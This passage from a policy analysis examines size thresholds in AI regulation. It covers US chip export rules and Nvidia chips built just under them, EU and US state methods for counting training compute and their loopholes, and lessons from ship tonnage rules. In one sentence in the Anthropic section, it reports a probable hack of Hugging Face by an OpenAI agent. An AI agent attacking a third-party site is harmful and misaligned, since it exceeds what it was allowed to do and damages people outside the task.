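### The 2023 rule: a new measure with the same number

A year later the government closed this route. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials wrote that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". They dropped the data rate, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies as the figure around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. The new rule uses two measures:

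Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each step counts as two operations in both TPP and data sheets, so TPP equals the listed speed multiplied by the bit length. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits.

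The government kept the main cutoff at 4,800 but stopped considering a chip's data rate. The A800 scored 4,992, so it became subject to the rule.

The rule uses performance density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The A100 has a die of 826 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 6.04. If a maker split it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density. All three would need a licence, because the rule requires one at 1,600 TPP if the density is 5.92 or more. Four equal chips would have a TPP of 1,248 each and would not need a licence, but the buyer would have to connect four times as many chips.

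The rule also created a middle tier, in which the exporter must notify the government in advance and wait up to 25 days for an answer.

| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| For data centres | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| For data centres | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| For data centres | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice |
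| For data centres | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice |
| For other uses, such as gaming | 4,800 or more | Any | Advance notice |

According to longform.social, a blog that summarises Nvidia's annual report, the October 2023 export controls affected products including the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. Nvidia then made the H20 for data centres and the RTX 4090 D for gamers.

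The next table compares each altered chip with the original. The scores are calculated from Nvidia's published speeds or, for the H20, from specifications reported in the trade press.

| Rule | Original chip | Altered chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: score of 4,800 and data rate of 600 GB/s | A100: 4,992 and 600 GB/s | A800: 4,992 and 400 GB/s |
| 2022: same | H100: about 15,830 and 900 GB/s | H800: about 15,830 and 400 GB/s |
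| 2023: TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | H100: about 15,830, density 19.4 | H20: 2,368, density 2.9 |
| 2023: TPP of 4,800 for gaming chips | RTX 4090: about 5,285 | RTX 4090 D: about 4,710 |

The RTX 4090 D is 2% under its cutoff. Nvidia cut the RTX 4090's active processing cores by 11%, from 16,384 to 14,592, and kept the 24 gigabytes of memory. For most buyers the two cards are nearly interchangeable. Nvidia also gained less by avoiding the cutoff than it did with a data-centre chip, since the original card needed advance notice rather than a licence.

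The H20's score is 1.3% below the 2,400 cutoff, and its density is below the cutoff of 3.2, so it needed neither a licence nor advance notice. Press reports describe it as an H100 with parts of the chip switched off. The density formula counts the whole die, so idle silicon lowers the result. A chip with the H20's score needs a die of more than 740 square millimetres to stay below 3.2, and the H100's die measures 814. A chip with the same performance on a cheaper die below that size would have required advance notice. Deep frames in American ships similarly added steel to lower a measurement.

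### What the H20 gave up and kept

Training depends heavily on arithmetic. The H20 performs about 15% as much arithmetic per second as the H100, so a developer would need six or seven H20s to match the calculating speed of one H100.

However, the H20 kept the H100's data rate of 900 GB/s and had better memory. It had 96 gigabytes, which it could read at about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3,350 GB/s for the H100. The 2023 rule did not include memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory.

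Memory bandwidth matters most in inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight. The H20 can read that about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times, so for a single user the H20 could be up to 19% faster.

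The H20's arithmetic speed hardly limits it in this case. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two per weight, and at 8 bits the H20 can perform 296 trillion a second, enough for about 2,100 tokens. An operator can use the spare capacity by serving many people at once, because one reading of the weights then produces a token for each of them. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295, leaving out the memory needed for each conversation. The H100 is therefore much better for busy services and for reading long documents, which takes a lot of arithmetic at once, while the H20 is very good at producing long answers for a moderate number of users.

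### Evasion or compliance

Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) describes the H20 as a product Nvidia "explicitly designed to comply" with earlier rules. On this view, the cutoffs worked, because Chinese customers received weaker chips and an American company kept the revenue. The government wanted to restrict the most powerful chips without unduly interfering with trade. It had considered chips just below the licence cutoff and chosen to require only advance notice for some of them.

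The other reading is that Nvidia found the feature it could most easily give up and sold China nearly everything the rule was meant to withhold. The US government itself wrote in 2023 about preventing "technical workarounds".

The evasion reading fits the A800 and H800 better. They kept their full processing power, Chinese developers could make up for much of the lost data rate, and officials changed the rule within about a year. The H20 is a harder case because it was far weaker for training, the main concern in the 2023 rule, so by that standard the rule worked. The chip remained valuable for inference because officials had not chosen a measure that would restrict inference performance.

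In both cases Nvidia responded much faster than a shipyard could, because a chipmaker can disable part of an existing product and sell the new version within months. Nvidia also had to expect the cutoffs to move. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary of the 2023 rule by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cited press reports that updates would come at least once a year. The prospect of regular updates made any one design less valuable, but not enough to deter Nvidia.

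### The H20 ban and the sales terms of 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its data rate or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. The order brought back data rate as a criterion and added memory bandwidth. It used the H20's specifications as the cutoff, so Nvidia could not avoid the requirement simply by lowering the chip's processing score by a few percent.

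Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the requirement also covered the MI308 chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. They noted that the H20 was slower than Nvidia's best chips at training but competitive at inference.

The order shows how much Nvidia had been earning from a chip that stayed under the cutoff. In the quarter that ended on 27 April, the company sold $4.6 billion of H20s, or about 10% of its revenue, nearly all of it before the order (Nvidia, 2025). It could not ship another $2.5 billion of the chips, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments.

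In August 2025 the US government licensed some H20 sales after all, and officials said they expected 15% or more of the revenue in return. The chip had not changed, but the government had moved from a technical cutoff to permission on commercial terms. The licensed sales brought in only about $60 million, according to Nvidia's annual report of February 2026. By then Chinese regulators had urged companies not to buy the chip.

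### The 2026 rule for stronger chips

In January 2026 the government became willing to consider sales of much stronger chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now decide case by case instead of presuming refusal.

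The rule raised the TPP cutoff from 4,800 to more than four times that and formally added memory bandwidth to the measure. It names two eligible chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,920 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. That TPP is 0.4% below the new cutoff, but AMD launched the chip in 2024, long before the cutoff existed. Officials seem to have set the cutoff to fit existing products, so a product just under a cutoff was not always designed to meet it.

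Several conditions also make it harder to design a chip for the cutoff:

- **US sales.** The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the government published the rule. The total TPP exported to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received in the same product. A chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero.
- **Independent tests.** A US laboratory with no stake in the sale must test samples from every shipment. The earlier rules relied on the maker's own claims.
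- **Changes to the product.** The exporter must explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch.

*BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post from the data-centre company Introl, adds that the sales are subject to a 25% tariff. In February 2026 Nvidia received a licence for small quantities of the H200, but had earned nothing from it when the company published its annual report that month.

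### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting time on them in another country over the internet, which requires no redesign. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, describes a case in Norway. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, used the chips through a Singaporean subsidiary that had a contract with the British data-centre company Nscale and supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The B200 is more powerful than any chip eligible under the January rule.

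The government had known about such arrangements since at least 2023, when it noted in a rule that Chinese companies were reportedly using data centres abroad and asked cloud companies how it might regulate this. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. It was less clear which rules applied when another company held the chips and rented out their use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl.

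The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide, and it also covers data centres that start serving such customers after receiving the chips.

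This changes the approach more than any earlier revision did. The older rules depended on how powerful a single chip was and where it was going. The new one adds up the capacity that a group of customers can use, so weaker chips give no exemption if a data centre has enough of them. Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. The 2,000 B200s in the Norwegian case total about 72 million TPP, six times the cutoff.

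The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also included an aggregate limit. Its exception for small shipments would have let exporters send each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The Trump administration decided not to enforce that rule, and the November rule formally repeals most of it.

The new cutoff also gives operators a reason to stay just below it. An operator could offer Chinese customers 11.9 million TPP at one site and the same at another. At that rate, ByteDance's chips would need at least seven sites. To prevent this, the rule counts data centres together if they share resources and work as a unified whole. Sites that aren't linked in this way would be much less useful for training a large model, but they could still handle inference, because separate data centres can answer different users' questions independently. Morrison Foerster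 advises operators to check whether the government might count their sites together, and to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

Data centres that already provided more than the cutoff to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The government also asserts in the rule that some earlier arrangements broke the law, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The government is accepting comments until 19 January, and the firm expects the size of the cutoff and the method for adding up sites to be among the main points of dispute.

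## Training-compute cutoffs: what is counted and whether developers stay below

A regulator can check a chip's speed on its data sheet or in a laboratory, but cannot measure training compute from a finished model. To know whether a model passed 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, the regulator needs the developer's records, and the developer must first decide which calculations to count. The EU has published detailed instructions for this, while California and New York have only short definitions.

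### How developers estimate training compute

For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*C* is training compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (the model's weights and similar adjustable numbers), and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

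The formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, putting 600 billion into the formula would overstate its compute by a factor of 15.

Suppose a developer wants to keep a dense model of 100 billion parameters below the EU cutoff of 10^25 operations. The developer uses an earlier model of the same size to generate some of the training text, and fine-tunes the new model after its main training run. Generating text takes only the two operations per parameter per token needed for prediction.

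| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 15 × 10^12 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing 1.5 trillion tokens of training text | 2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^12 | 0.3 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning on 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 9.9 × 10^24 |

The total is 1% below the cutoff. Another 170 billion tokens of training, about 1% of the original text, would take the model over.

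A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At half their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would need about 23 days to train this model. At 40%, they would perform 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the same 23 days. An outsider who knows the chips and the dates but not the share of top speed achieved can therefore still misjudge the total by a wide margin.

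### What the EU counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In general, a provider (the company that puts a model on the EU market) must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning. Each operation counts the same regardless of the bit length of the numbers, whereas the US chip rules adjust for it.

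The count also includes compute used to write synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The guidelines list several things that a provider may leave out:

- writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave
- experiments that contribute only by teaching the researchers something
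- training an earlier model that the new one learns from
- training helper models, such as those that score answers during training

The exemption for tests avoids a problem that the US Coast Guard faced with safety features on ships. If tests counted, a developer near the cutoff could leave more compute for training by testing less. The exemption is also hard to exploit, because a test that makes the model more capable does not qualify.

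The exemption for public data is easier to use. A developer could publish its synthetic data and then exclude the compute used to generate it. In the example above, this would free 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train on another 500 billion tokens, but competitors would get the data too.

The EU also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. For this threshold, it counts only compute that directly adjusts the model's parameters, so the same model can have two different compute totals.

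Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 9.9 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that actually used almost 1.3 × 10^25. Providers must estimate the compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the cutoff. Those who expect to stay below it must keep counting for as long as they develop the model, since later updates add to the total.

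### When a modified model counts as new

Everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run counts as part of the same model, so the provider cannot split 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP between an original model and an update and count each separately.

A company that changes another company's model normally becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant cutoff instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The European Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a larger model.

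This leaves a gap when one company builds on another's model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the systemic-risk cutoff, but the second company has added only 22% to the first company's compute, so it normally has no duties as a provider. The first company has duties only for its own model, which is below the cutoff.

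The one-third line is also a notch, because a company that crosses it takes on a provider's duties. The Commission says few modifications may reach the line today and describes it as mainly a rule for the future.

### The California and New York definitions

California's SB 53 counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. The law covers a company once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so the company can't wait until the run ends to comply.

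New York's amended law has a similar definition. The bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 also had cost tests. It covered an ordinary frontier model only if compute costs exceeded $100 million, and it covered a model trained on a frontier model's outputs if that training cost more than $5 million.

The state definitions have no list of exceptions like the EU's and no margin of error. They also have no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Without such a rule, a company that lightly fine-tunes another company's model arguably has a frontier model of its own, because the count includes the original training run.

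### Compute that a count may leave out

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four ways to make a model more capable without a matching increase in the training compute counted under a rule. They wrote before the EU guidelines and SB 53, so their proposals refer to President Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act and an earlier, vetoed California bill. The table compares those proposals with the current rules.

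| Method | EU | California and New York | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counted; another company's work matters only above one third | Counted | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Learning from an earlier model | Earlier model's training left out; private text it writes is counted | Not mentioned in California's definition | Cover models whose "teacher" is over the cutoff, or use a cutoff ten times lower |
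| Expanding a trained model | Both stages counted | Probably counted as a material change | Halve the cutoff, or lower it to about a fifth |
| More compute per answer | Not counted | Not counted | Add the training compute it replaces |

Fine-tuning was the clearest gap in the older American rules. The executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, and the vetoed bill counted it only if the original model was already over the cutoff. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to exclude ordinary fine-tuning, which typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, but include fine-tuning heavy enough to amount to retraining.

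To find a dividing line, they asked how much extra compute measurably improves a model. Prediction error varies by about 1% through chance, so they looked for a fall of 2%. In the research they used, error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2% fall therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute, an increase they rounded up to 15%.

That line would give developers another cutoff to stay under. A model with 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP of original training and 1.3 × 10^25 of fine-tuning has used a total of 1.03 × 10^26. Under the proposal, it would count as only 9.0 × 10^25 because the fine-tuning is 14.4% of the original training compute. California's simpler rule would cover it. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can matter. The two researchers themselves cite a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1% of the original compute.

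In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The compute savings vary widely. In one set of experiments, the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, while other ways of reusing models saved about 90%. Suppose a teacher has 500 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Generating 2 trillion tokens for a student takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the student takes another 3 × 10^24. The total counted under EU rules for the student is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the cutoff. Including the teacher's training, the total is 5.5 × 10^25.

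The compute used to train the teacher model is treated like an exempt space on a ship. It contributes to the student's capabilities, so it would count under the general rule, but the list of exceptions excludes it and the developer still benefits from it.

The exemption is more useful to a company that distills someone else's model than to a developer that trained the teacher itself and sells it in the EU, because that developer still has duties for the teacher. Keeping the teacher private may not avoid those duties, since the European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company needs it internally to provide a product.

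Lowering the cutoff tenfold for such student models would be crude because the amount of compute saved varies so much from case to case. If most new models learn partly from older ones, the lower cutoff would also become the normal one.

Model expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing the training. In experiments, it saved between 20 and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The EU counts the compute used in both stages, so the saving is unlike an exempt space on a ship, because the developer has used fewer operations and none are left out of the total. A lower cutoff for expanded models would be an attempt to correct for efficiency, and officials would need similar corrections for every other improvement in training.

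Inference compute poses a different problem because developers can substitute it for training compute, by having a model reason for longer or make many attempts at a question and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per request can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The gains continue further for mathematics and coding.

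The 100-billion-parameter model in the example uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. A thousand attempts at a question take 2 × 10^17 FLOP, about one fifty-millionth of the model's training compute. An operator can easily do this for a few important questions, but doing it for 50 million would use as much compute as training did. This differs from any exempt space on a ship because the operator must use the extra compute again for every answer.

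Under the proposal, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as 10^26 if it used 1,000 times the usual compute per request. But a developer can't be sure before training how customers will run the model. The two researchers concede that heavy inference may be too expensive to be a popular way to avoid the rules, and that officials would struggle to monitor the hundreds of smaller models that could use it.

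### Could anyone see bunching?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. That count leaves out models just below the cutoff, so it cannot show whether other developers kept their models under it.

Errors in the estimates make the test much harder. In an invented example, each range starts with 20 models. Every developer who would have used between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP then stops just below 10^25, which is an extreme response. About two-thirds of an outsider's estimates fall within a factor of two of the true value.

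| Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Models without a cutoff | Models with a cutoff | Expected count from the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5–5 | 20 | 20 | 21 |
| 5–10 | 20 | 40 | 22 |
| **10–20** | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| 20–40 | 20 | 20 | 18 |

In reality, 40 models fall in the range below the cutoff and none in the range above it, but the estimates put 22 below and 19 above. Chance alone typically moves a count of 20 by four or five, so nobody could detect even a pile-up this large. If the typical error were 30%, the estimates would put about 27 models below and 16 above, which would be suggestive but not conclusive.

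Public lists have other gaps. The charts in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* show only models for which it has estimates, and those estimates depend on what companies make public. To find image and video models above 10^25, Epoch AI looked at user preferences and developers' computing resources. A search aimed at models over the line may miss those just under it. Companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, but Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that they already know the figures and could publish them at once.

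The EU's AI Office is better placed to run the test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must document their computing resources and hand over the documents on request. The office could therefore collect compute figures for models above and below the cutoff. It would have less information on freely licensed open models below the cutoff, which are exempt from this duty.

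Any test on today's models would also be early. The EU duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Before the Commission could use these powers, a developer had less to gain from staying under the cutoff.

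### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

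These models are below the American cutoff, but this is not good evidence of bunching. Some used much less than 10^26, whereas a developer trying only to avoid the law would stop just under it. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in capabilities to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has also proposed that lawmakers lower the cutoff to 10^25, a change McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company shrinking its training runs to avoid the law would have little reason to ask for this, although a lower cutoff would also bring competitors under the law.

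McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. This was probably the July hack of the site by an OpenAI agent, which Stan (2026) mentions in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If so, a model below the cutoff was capable of a serious attack.

### Avoidance or ordinary cost saving

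Developers have reasons to save compute even without a cutoff. A smaller model is cheaper to train and run, and distillation and expansion were common research topics before any law mentioned FLOP. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP may simply be the best product its developer could make for the money.

Better evidence of avoidance would be a choice that makes sense only because of the rule. For example, a developer might stop a training run while prediction error was still falling fast enough to justify continuing, or publish valuable synthetic data just to remove it from the count. Internal plans that mention the cutoff would be more informative than a public estimate of total training compute.

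Changing the cutoff would provide another test. When Japan moved the steps in its fuel-economy rules, the bunching of cars moved with them. If the EU raised its cutoff to 10^26, a cluster below 10^25 caused by the rule should disappear among new models, while one caused by budgets should remain until the budgets change.

### How many models will cross

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would exceed each cutoff. The table gives the total by the end of each year, with the range that should contain the true number 90% of the time.

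| End of year | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They projected the total compute available for AI. One source estimated that it would grow 3.4 times a year and another 6.3 times. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced a rate of about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. The largest model would take between 5 and 50% of the training compute, and the rest would go to models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values.

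When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell within its range. This is a weak test, because they had built the method using data from the same years. The method also gave 23 models over 10^25 at the end of 2024, close to Epoch AI's count of 24, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to its estimated value.

By April 2025 there were about 30 public models over 10^25 and two over 10^26. Epoch AI's later figure of 33 is undated and covers only disclosed models, so it isn't enough to check the forecast for 10^25. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU cutoff in the months after April 2026.

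The forecast number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations looks too high. The law firm Crowell & Moring counted only a handful in 2026, while the forecast has at least 12 by the end of the year in 95% of its simulations. Anthropic's disclosure also suggests the forecast is too high, because it shows that a leading developer released mostly smaller models. Counting undisclosed training runs could narrow the gap.

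Even an accurate forecast would not give the number of models the laws cover. Some models never reach the EU or American market, and companies that heavily modify a model may add to the number. The rules could also make developers less willing to release large models, in which case the forecasts would overstate the count.

### Where the ship comparison is weak

A shipowner who wants 510 GT gives up little by building a ship of 499 GT, and a developer close to a compute cutoff can also give up little by staying below it. Under the relationship that Pistillo and Villalobos use, stopping at 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.05 × 10^25 raises prediction error by only 0.7%, less than the variation due to chance. Ending a training run early is also easier than shortening a ship.

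But a leading developer wants far more compute than that. Stopping at 10^25 instead of 10^26 would raise prediction error by about 41%, and competitors would have much better models. Stopping would be worthwhile only if the duties were extremely expensive.

Staying below a threshold also benefits a developer for less time than it does a shipowner. A ship may keep its exemption for 25 years, while developers often replace a model within months. Training compute for frontier models has grown by a factor of four to five a year. If the compute a developer wants to use grows fourfold each year, it rises from 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25 in about seven weeks. After that, a small reduction would no longer be enough to stay below 10^25.

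A surveyor can remeasure a ship at any time, but training compute describes how a model was made, so officials must check records of chips, running times and data. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which contains a study for the EU, discusses how hard it is to verify the training runs that developers declare and to find the ones they don't. A model's count can also rise after release with further training. The example at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could be trained only one percent more before reaching the cutoff, so a cautious developer would stop earlier. This would spread any pile-up of models below the cutoff over a wider range and make it harder to see.

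### Which developers might stop short

Among developers whose ideal model is slightly over a cutoff, those with no other model above it have the most reason to stay below. A company that already has a covered model has hired the necessary staff and written its procedures, so complying for a second model costs less.

Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, which suggests roughly $10 million for 10^25, the EU cutoff. For some mid-sized EU companies with that budget, safety evaluations and incident reporting could be a noticeable expense. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany have pressed for a higher cutoff to reduce the burden on local companies. A developer who expects the cutoff to rise has an extra reason to stay below it for now.

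Developers of freely licensed open models face a larger jump in duties. Below 10^25 operations, they need not prepare technical documentation for officials or appoint a representative in the EU. When their model is classed as having systemic risk, they lose these exemptions and take on the additional safety duties at the same time.

In California and New York, duties increase most at 10^26 operations for a company with more than $500 million in revenue and no frontier model yet, such as a retailer or bank training its own model. Crossing the line would subject it to both levels of duties at once. A retailer or bank may also gain less from the last few percent of compute than a developer that competes on having the best model.

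## Choosing what to measure

A lawmaker who wants a size cutoff also has to choose which size to measure. Governments have used gross tonnage in rules on radios, oil pollution, crew certificates and fuel reports, although these concern quite different dangers. Baumler, in the study for the International Transport Workers' Federation, attributes this to convenience. The 1969 convention put gross tonnage on the front page of a certificate, and officials kept using it in new rules without asking whether it suited those rules.

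### Other measures for ship rules

Baumler's clearest example is ballast water. A ship with little cargo pumps seawater into tanks to stay stable, and when it empties them in another port it can release foreign species. The international convention on this problem uses a GT cutoff, but Baumler argues for one based on the capacity of the ballast tanks. Two ships of the same GT can carry very different amounts of ballast. An owner who fits smaller tanks to escape the rule also discharges less water, which lowers the risk of releasing foreign species. However, a ship with too little ballast may be less stable.

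For other rules, Baumler suggests measuring the number of people on board. This suits rules on lifeboats and evacuation. International safety law already treats a vessel as a passenger ship once it carries more than 12 passengers. An owner can avoid that cutoff only by carrying fewer passengers, which puts fewer people in danger. However, the number can change with every voyage, so an inspector has to count people as well as read a certificate.

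Canal authorities and shipbuilders already have their own measures. Shipbuilders use "compensated gross tonnage", which adjusts for the work needed to build different types of ship. Norway similarly switched from length to hold volume for its largest coastal boats to measure something closer to the aim of the rule.

### Why IMO members kept gross tonnage

In 2006 Australia asked the IMO to review the tonnage convention. The Netherlands supported the request in IMO's *Review of 1969 Tonnage Measurement Convention* (2006), citing harm to safety and to crews' living conditions. IMO's *Report of the correspondence group* (2010) shows how nine governments and three other organisations scored the options.

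| Option | For | Neutral | Against | A drawback that members named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer guidance on the existing measures | 9 | 3 | 0 | Owners still gain from small crew quarters |
| Wider use of net tonnage, which reflects cargo space | 5 | 5 | 2 | Could encourage very tall hulls that are hard to steer |
| A new net tonnage that includes deck cargo | 1 | 1 | 10 | Hard to calculate, and loads vary |
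| Length × breadth × draught (depth below the waterline) | 3 | 1 | 8 | Encourages boxy hulls that handle badly |

Most of these options concerned port fees, not safety cutoffs, but the objections apply to both. Each new measure would have given designers something else to minimise. Members also worried about the cost of remeasuring ships, the slow process for amending the convention and the difficulty of changing port practices. Some expected shipping companies to fight any compulsory measure that raised their fees. If the measure were optional, owners would choose whichever figure cost them less.

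Baumler adds that many delegations remembered the confusion of conflicting national rules and feared opening a "Pandora's box". Some also feared losing port income. Baumler considers this fear mistaken because ports can adjust their rates.

Members then considered leaving crew quarters out of gross tonnage. IMO's *Information collected by the correspondence group* (2013) records five respondents for and nine against the main proposal, which would have excluded living spaces that met international labour standards. Critics said that it required costly calculations and that owners could later turn cabins into storerooms. Nine respondents supported a recommendation to base fees on net tonnage, and four opposed it. But about a third of the world's ships already had the lowest net tonnage the convention allows, 30% of gross tonnage, so larger cabins would raise their net tonnage as well as their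 gross tonnage.

A poor measure can survive because many other rules and payments depend on it. AI law is much younger than shipping law, but California, New York and Illinois have already copied the threshold of 10^26 operations from a revoked executive order.

### Five questions for any measure

The history of ship measurement suggests five questions to ask before choosing a measure:

1. How closely does it track the risk?
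2. Can people know the figure before the duty has to begin?
3. Can an outsider check it?
4. What does it cost to lower the figure without lowering the risk?
5. What harm does lowering it do?

Register tonnage did badly on the last two criteria, as deep frames showed. Gross tonnage does better on the fourth, but it still rewards owners for shrinking cabins and engine rooms.

The table gives rough answers for six measures that an AI law could use. Much depends on how the law defines each one.

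| Measure | Tracks the risk | Known in time | Outsider can check | Cost of lowering the figure alone | Harm from lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely | Yes, before training | With company or data-centre records | Falls as methods improve | Usually small |
| Inference compute | Partly | No, it depends on later use | With the operator's records | Low if operators can divide the work | Usually small |
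| Capability tests | Best, for the dangers tested | Only once a model exists | With access to the model | Can be low near the line | Large if developers test less |
| Developer's revenue | Weakly | Yes, from past accounts | Easily, with audited accounts | High for a company that lives on sales | Usually small |
| Developer's research spending | Moderately | Yes, from accounts and budgets | With rules on what counts | Moderate if affiliates count together | Possible cuts to safety work |
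| Number of users | Tracks reach, not severity | No, only after release | Partly | Moderate | Fewer people can use the model |

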